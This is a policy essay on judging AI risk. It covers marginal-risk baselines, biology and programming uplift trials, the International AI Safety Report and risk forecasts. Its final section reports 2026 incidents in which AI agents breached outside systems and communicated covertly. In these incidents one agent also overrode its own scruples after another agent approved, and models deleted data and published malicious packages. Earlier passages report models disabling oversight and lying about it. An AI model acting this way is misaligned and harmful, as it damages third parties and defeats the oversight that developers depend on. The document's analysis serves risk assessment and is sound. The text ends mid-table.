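The central idea is sound, because restricting a chatbot prevents almost nothing if a criminal can get equally good instructions from a library. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies a similar test in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which recommends safety frameworks for severe risks that a model increases beyond what existing tools allow. But Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than most people do, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. A model that made an old crime ten times easier might not meet that definition, even though it would add a great deal of risk.

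The answer also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model with the AI already available, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it. After ten releases, the chance of success would be 6.2 times what it was at the start, though no developer would have reported an increase above 20%.

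Some companies go further and allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models. They observe that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more people. They also doubt that weakening safeguards in this way would leave total risk unchanged, since some harms grow with the number of users and people can combine two models to do what neither could do alone. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* adds that one company's share of the total risk cannot be very small, because there are only three to ten frontier developers.

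A competitor's model is usually the wrong baseline for a government, which can regulate the competitor too. The exception is a model that people can already download, because no government can recall it. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet in 2023, avoids most of these problems. The biology trials use roughly this baseline, since they compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

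### The biology trials of 2024

The first trials tested planning. The research organisation RAND gave 45 people either internet access alone or internet access and an AI model, and had experts score their plans for a biological attack. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully publish its methods.

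Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed these results in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the language models of the day posed no immediate risk. They stressed that getting information is only an early step towards an attack. Their conclusion was a reasonable reading of the evidence on GPT-4 and supported Lofgren's remark in August 2024 about the lack of scientific evidence. But a real effect may fail to reach statistical significance, especially in a small trial. Bengio and colleagues add that the participants may have been unrepresentative and that the results soon went out of date.

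### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

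For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Five of the 76 participants without AI completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

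Other results leaned in AI's favour. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group.

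Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

The researchers had designed the trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer participants succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

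### Novices at a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect on work done entirely on a screen. The study used eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without AI.

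In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, which is a large gain. The paper says AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this description, but the figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that experts also attempted. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some novices were probably overruling correct answers or asking poor questions.

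Zhang and colleagues also found that 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards, because the problems were research questions and some participants may never have triggered a refusal.

### Why the two results differ

| Study and outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: completed all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
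| Laboratory: completed the cell culture task | 55% | 69% |
| Computer: average accuracy, adjusted | about 5% | over 17% |
| Computer: score on virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: score on a virology design task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The choice of models does not explain the difference, because both studies included Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance is also a weak explanation, because the two studies' intervals barely overlap. The lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval implies that AI made novices about 2.4 times as accurate, and the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval is 2.6.

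The type of task probably matters most. A participant at a computer can hand in whatever the model wrote, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that many did. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the advice into careful movements and notice when something looks wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an earlier pilot study, separates these two effects and uses the term "real uplift" only for gains in practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

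Beginners also struggle to recognise bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. In the cell culture task, participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

The last row of the table suggests another reason. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper on which a task was based, the advantage of having AI disappeared. Much of the uplift on the other problems may therefore have come from finding and explaining information. (The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so it is not a clean comparison.)

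Developers' own trials fit the same pattern. In Anthropic's small planning trial, novices scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects later results from developers' reports and finds large uplift in knowledge but low and uncertain uplift across the whole process of making a weapon. In the trial of one 2026 model, no plan both showed high uplift and seemed likely to succeed.

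### Programmers who worked more slowly with AI

Policymakers also have to allow for the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests and in real use. The best-known example comes from a trial of software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one.

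The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

This result conflicts mostly with the idea that a one-hour time horizon means AI can do an expert's next hour of work, and less with the capability tests themselves. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. But METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers to a project, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that rate, a task that takes one of these programmers two hours might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far beyond the model's horizon.

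Results also vary with the setting. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. METR's volunteers chose their own tasks, and one of them described in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* holding back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Random assignment made the comparison fair for the tasks that programmers submitted, but it could not correct for those they left out.

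That problem undermined METR's next trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and other programmers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

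Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial, and METR (2026) has since surveyed technical workers. It calls surveys flawed but useful, and warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Participants in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points, which is a good reason to treat self-reports with caution.

In early 2026, an official who cited the 19% slowdown as proof that capability tests exaggerate what AI can do would have been relying on a result about year-old tools. The slowdown was still useful evidence that a model can score well on tests before it helps experts with familiar work.

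### What officials could learn from the trials

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Between those dates, METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon more than tripled. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills will all improve.

The trial included Claude Opus 4 and, from its seventh week, GPT-5, two of the models that developers released with precautionary safeguards in 2025. The result suggests that these models probably gave modest help with practical work. But it would not have justified dropping the safeguards, because it could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

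Ruling out a modest effect would take a much larger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. That is more than 20 times as many people as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where each participant worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

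Even the usual threshold for statistical significance may be too lenient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers claim a new effect only if chance would produce such a result less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the customary 5%. METR's finding of a slowdown would not meet that threshold, while Zhang and colleagues' finding of uplift would meet it easily. The guidelines also advise readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and models.

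Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that bias the result in both directions. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. But participants could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes and may gain more from its correct answers.

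Officials in February 2026 therefore had good reason to discount, but not ignore, AI models' high scores on biology questions. For beginners doing practical work, an uplift of around 1.4 was a better guess than no uplift or the larger effect seen in computer-based tasks. Anyone planning rules for later models needed to allow for a larger uplift.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that future studies pay more attention to how AI helps people and less to whether the overall effect is significant. This would make slow trials more useful to policymakers. If a trial shows that beginners fail because models give wrong answers at a particular step, testers can check each new model for the same mistakes without running another eight-week trial.

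## Expert assessments and forecasts

Few officials have time to read laboratory trials or system cards, so most rely on experts' summaries of what the evidence shows. The *International AI Safety Report* was the broadest such summary. A few surveys collected specialists' estimates of the probability of disaster.

### How the international report is made

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a shared account of the science on AI. For the 2026 edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. The 29 countries included China, India and Britain but not the United States.

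More than 30 people wrote the report. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior scientists and the panel commented on a combined draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. A finding that neither camp rejects deserves more trust than one team's opinion. But where the experts disagree, the text often only lists the opposing views, which does not help an official choose between them.

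The process is also slow. When the first edition came out in January 2025, models that reason step by step were new and their implications uncertain. By October they were everyday tools, as the report's leaders wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, so they began publishing short updates. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that October, warned that longer autonomous operation and better reasoning were creating new problems for biological security, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI itself. The second update, in November, found that developers had better ways to train safer models and monitor their outputs, but that how well these measures prevented harm was often uncertain.

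### What changed between January 2025 and February 2026

The kind of evidence in the February 2026 edition varies widely by hazard. For cyberattacks, much of it comes from real events. Since the first edition, evidence had emerged that attackers were using AI in real operations, and Bengio and colleagues called it strong. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out entirely on its own.

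It was much less clear that AI had made cyberattacks more common or more damaging. One security company counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than the year before, but Bengio and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and ransomware was limited and probably secondary. Better detection can also make attacks look more frequent.

Tests of hacking ability gave mixed results too. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. Another system finished in the top 3% of a contest for high school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

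The evidence on biological weapons came from tests, small trials and developers' own precautions, and no attack had been recorded. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers had used a specialised AI model to design a substantially modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

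Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI had given "substantial assistance" in a recent trial with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier trials had found little or no effect. The recent trial was Anthropic's small planning trial of Claude Opus 4, and Bengio and colleagues added that larger studies were needed. Hong and colleagues published a larger study the same month, reporting that AI had not helped novices complete the central laboratory tasks. The international report considered only evidence published before December 2025, so the summary that officials in New Delhi received was already out of date on one of its most important questions.

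Loss of control has the least direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against people's wishes and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Some experts think it could cause human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

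The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by Bengio and colleagues, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of human control. AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In laboratory settings, however, models had shown early forms of some behaviours relevant to this risk. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model took code that researchers had presented as its own and copied it to a new server. The main change since the report's first edition was that models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight.

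The judgement was a fair reading of the evidence but was likely to become outdated quickly. It relied largely on models failing tests, and Bengio and colleagues reported in the same edition that models were increasingly able to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. It also covered only the systems of the day, so it gave little reassurance to an official writing rules for 2028. It concerned only the most severe scenarios, so it would not have been contradicted if a model had broken out of a test and its developer had then shut it down.

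### Putting a probability on an epidemic

The chapters on cyberattacks and biological risks do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is in a given year. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most direct attempt to turn a capability test into a probability of harm. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a news story carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

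Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

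The experts also thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if the most advanced models were also closed to public download and protected against jailbreaks, and if major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Since the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, a cut of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

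Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, testing by the institute and SecureBio showed that o3 had already matched them.

Simply replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would still be a mistake. The experts gave 1.25% for a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza and 1.5% for one in which it does well on a troubleshooting test, though the first ability is far more alarming. The gap may be noise, but it suggests that the experts were not distinguishing finely between capabilities.

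In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey that gives a stronger reason for doubt. The institute asked 77 people about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. It had first heard of the trial in August 2025, so the survey took place months after o3 had matched the virologists. If passing that test multiplied the risk by five, the median estimate should have been around 1.5%. It was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths.

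The two surveys asked different people, and several developers had installed stronger safeguards by the second one, so the figures do not directly contradict each other. But people who imagine a surprising result may react more strongly than people who have lived with it for a few months. They may also take an early success as a sign that AI is progressing quickly in general, in which case not all of the extra risk they report comes from the ability they were asked about.

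*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) breaks the risk into separate estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. It considers only individuals and groups of up to five, and counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people.

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently carry out an attack without being stopped, and that a fifth of attacks would start an epidemic. The estimated yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15%, which implies that each of these people has, on average, roughly a 1 in 12 million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza and also helped attackers plan, the number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000. The risk would rise only sevenfold,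 to 1.0%, because Righetti expects most of the newly capable people to be less likely to attempt an attack.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk without the new ability | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by up to five people | 0.15% | 1.0% if AI helps with laboratory work and planning |
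| Righetti, outside reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as successful in a laboratory |

These estimates are closer than one might expect, but they are not independent. Righetti was also an author of the institute's first study, and the institute helped survey Righetti's reviewers. There is also great uncertainty around the medians. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without that help.

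### Forecasts of capability

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easy to score because the systems can be tested when the forecast date arrives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances those leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

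Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

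Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several are Todd's own, so this is not a representative sample. A different group did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to one survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. The survey's worst miss was on a test of hacking skills, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. An official relying on even this well-informed group would have underestimated the hacking ability that alarmed Washington a few months later.

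Officials could have learned before Todd's article that forecasts tended to predict AI advances too late. The institute's July 2025 study had already found an error of about five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores 38 questions from its 2022 tournament, also found that participants had underestimated AI's results on standard tests, and that superforecasters had underestimated them the most.

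Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated how well novices would do with it in a real laboratory. When the institute asked about the laboratory trial, the median forecast for novices with AI was about five times the actual success rate of 5.2%. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 16%. This ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The underestimates on tests therefore did not mean that officials should have raised every estimate of harm.

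Todd's review contains a milder example of the same pattern. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd thinks they were right. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Companies can evidently sell a lot of AI before its effects appear in national statistics.

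### Forecasts of catastrophe

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in the same way. If the true yearly risk is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without a human-caused epidemic of the kind the institute asked about. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to one, and by then the technology would have changed too much for the answer to be useful.

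Forecasters' accuracy on other questions does not establish that their estimates of outbreak risk are reliable. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the laboratory trial were most accurate, the median estimate of that risk was 0.18%, not far below the 0.3% for the whole group. Predicting how many novices will keep cells alive for eight weeks requires some of the same knowledge as predicting bioterrorism, but it does not require knowing how many people want to commit mass murder.

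The lack of a base rate makes this worse. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires. Biological attacks are very rare, and people disagree about whether some outbreaks, such as the influenza outbreak of 1977, began with laboratory accidents. By the rule of three, a century without a human-caused epidemic of this size would only put the risk below about 3% a year, which is higher than every central estimate in the table. Officials therefore cannot use history to judge which of those estimates is best. Righetti's stepwise method makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but one of the most important, how many capable people would attempt an attack, is still largely a matter of judgement.

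With so little evidence to go on, experts disagree widely. In the institute's later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% risk but not at 0.005%, quoting only the median of 0.3% hides the disagreement that matters to the decision.

Risk estimates also depend on who is asked. In a separate survey that the institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity before 2030. The specialists' estimate was about five times as high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates the implied yearly risk as 0.18% for specialists and 0.04% for superforecasters. Only 14 specialists took part. People who think a danger is serious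 are more likely to make a career of studying it, and the 2025 study drew some of its experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity. Selection can't fully explain the 2025 results, however, because superforecasters with no such career gave similar figures.

AI may soon make forecasts much cheaper. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems already equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, are harder, and it is unclear how much of that skill carries over. The institute's question about virology tests and epidemics was also conditional, and it concerned an event so rare that even a perfect forecaster could not easily demonstrate its skill.

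Officials could make such judgements more useful by asking people in advance how various trial results would change their estimates, as the laboratory survey did for the outbreak risk. After the disappointing result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably. Respondents may have converged partly because they saw one another's forecasts, so their agreement does not prove that the new figure is more accurate.

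Participants also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and still only 5% of people succeeded without it, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7%. Officials who think that estimate is too high or too low can say so before the result is known.

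## What the incidents of 2026 confirmed and what they did not

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any person directing their steps. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems, the earliest in January. These events partly test the evidence officials had in February. They concern hacking and human control of AI, so they cannot resolve questions about biological weapons.

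### The breach of Hugging Face

The trouble began during training, two months before the breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task using tools such as a command line. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately and without internet access. But on 12 May one of them left a note for the others on an internal service that supplied them with software, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but when the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Staff repaired the service and the tests resumed.

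The test contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up. By 8 July they had a new message board, and two days later they had working credentials for Hugging Face, where they were trying to find answers or learn how the scoring worked. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

METR and the research organisation Redwood Research studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Some agents refused to take part. Another agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, but continued after a second agent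 gave it permission. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because many already had answers that OpenAI's scoring would accept.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services and copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

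Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) listed the breach on 20 July without naming a developer. Inside OpenAI, the agents had gone on to gain full control of a research cluster. Staff started shutting down the tests in response to an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It deactivated the research model and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

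Most of what is known about the damage comes from the two companies. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the intrusion or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents by the following day, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth among records that the first search had missed. A scan of roughly 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

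In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target. But Anthropic and the company that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and the internet connection was open.

| Model | What it did | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Nobody noticed until August |
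| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, reached several hundred rows of data and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | The package site's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
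| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

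These incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's in some respects. Each run involved a single agent, and none tried to hide what it had done. The models also did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

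Other testers reported similar incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

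In the January incident, a model broke into real companies' systems, but its developer still did not know this when the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February. A law requiring developers to report incidents would therefore not have revealed it to officials. But Anthropic had the records all along and found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look.

### Misaligned models or careless companies

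On 1 July, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, a new UN scientific panel warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the 40-member panel.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. Researchers had long warned that loss of control could occur if an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel accepts that OpenAI overlooked basic security, but it is more concerned that current training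 methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. If so, safeguards that work today may fail against agents that understand and plan around them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. The panel's press release goes further and describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". That is a broad conclusion to draw from a case in which OpenAI had left much of its usual protection switched off.

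Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's emphasis on misalignment. They argue that the system did "exactly what it was built to do", and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any limits. On their view, talk of misalignment shifts blame from the company to its product and makes the product sound more powerful. They would rely on corporate liability, which can be applied without settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

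Tucker and colleagues also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of their motives, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible in context. Anthropic's experience supports this caution, and the company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. But accepting what Claude wrote had led Anthropic to the milder diagnosis. It reached the more serious one partly by changing the evidence and observing what Claude did, a method that doesn't depend on whether Claude's written reasoning is sincere.

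Both accounts can be true of what happened, because OpenAI chose the training, the impossible tasks and the weak monitoring, but they lead to different expectations about the future. If the main problem was carelessness, companies can fix it with isolation, monitoring and someone with the authority to stop a test, and liability would give them a reason to. Such incidents need not become more common as models become more capable. If training itself produces agents that evade limits, better models will find more ways through the same defences, and even a careful company may fail to prevent incidents.

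OpenAI's investigation supports both sides. The instructions and controls around its public products can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach had it been running then. But attempts to probe the limits of the test environment and to communicate without permission became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model. Anthropic also found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

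The best reading is that ordinary precautions would probably have prevented these particular incidents, but the models' behaviour made those precautions necessary. Liability is a reasonable response to the failure to take them. But the panel notes that courts would struggle to decide what counts as reasonable care with advanced AI, and that some losses could be too large for any one company to pay.

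### Indicators and outcomes compared

| Hazard | Indicators before the summer of 2026 | Outcomes by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
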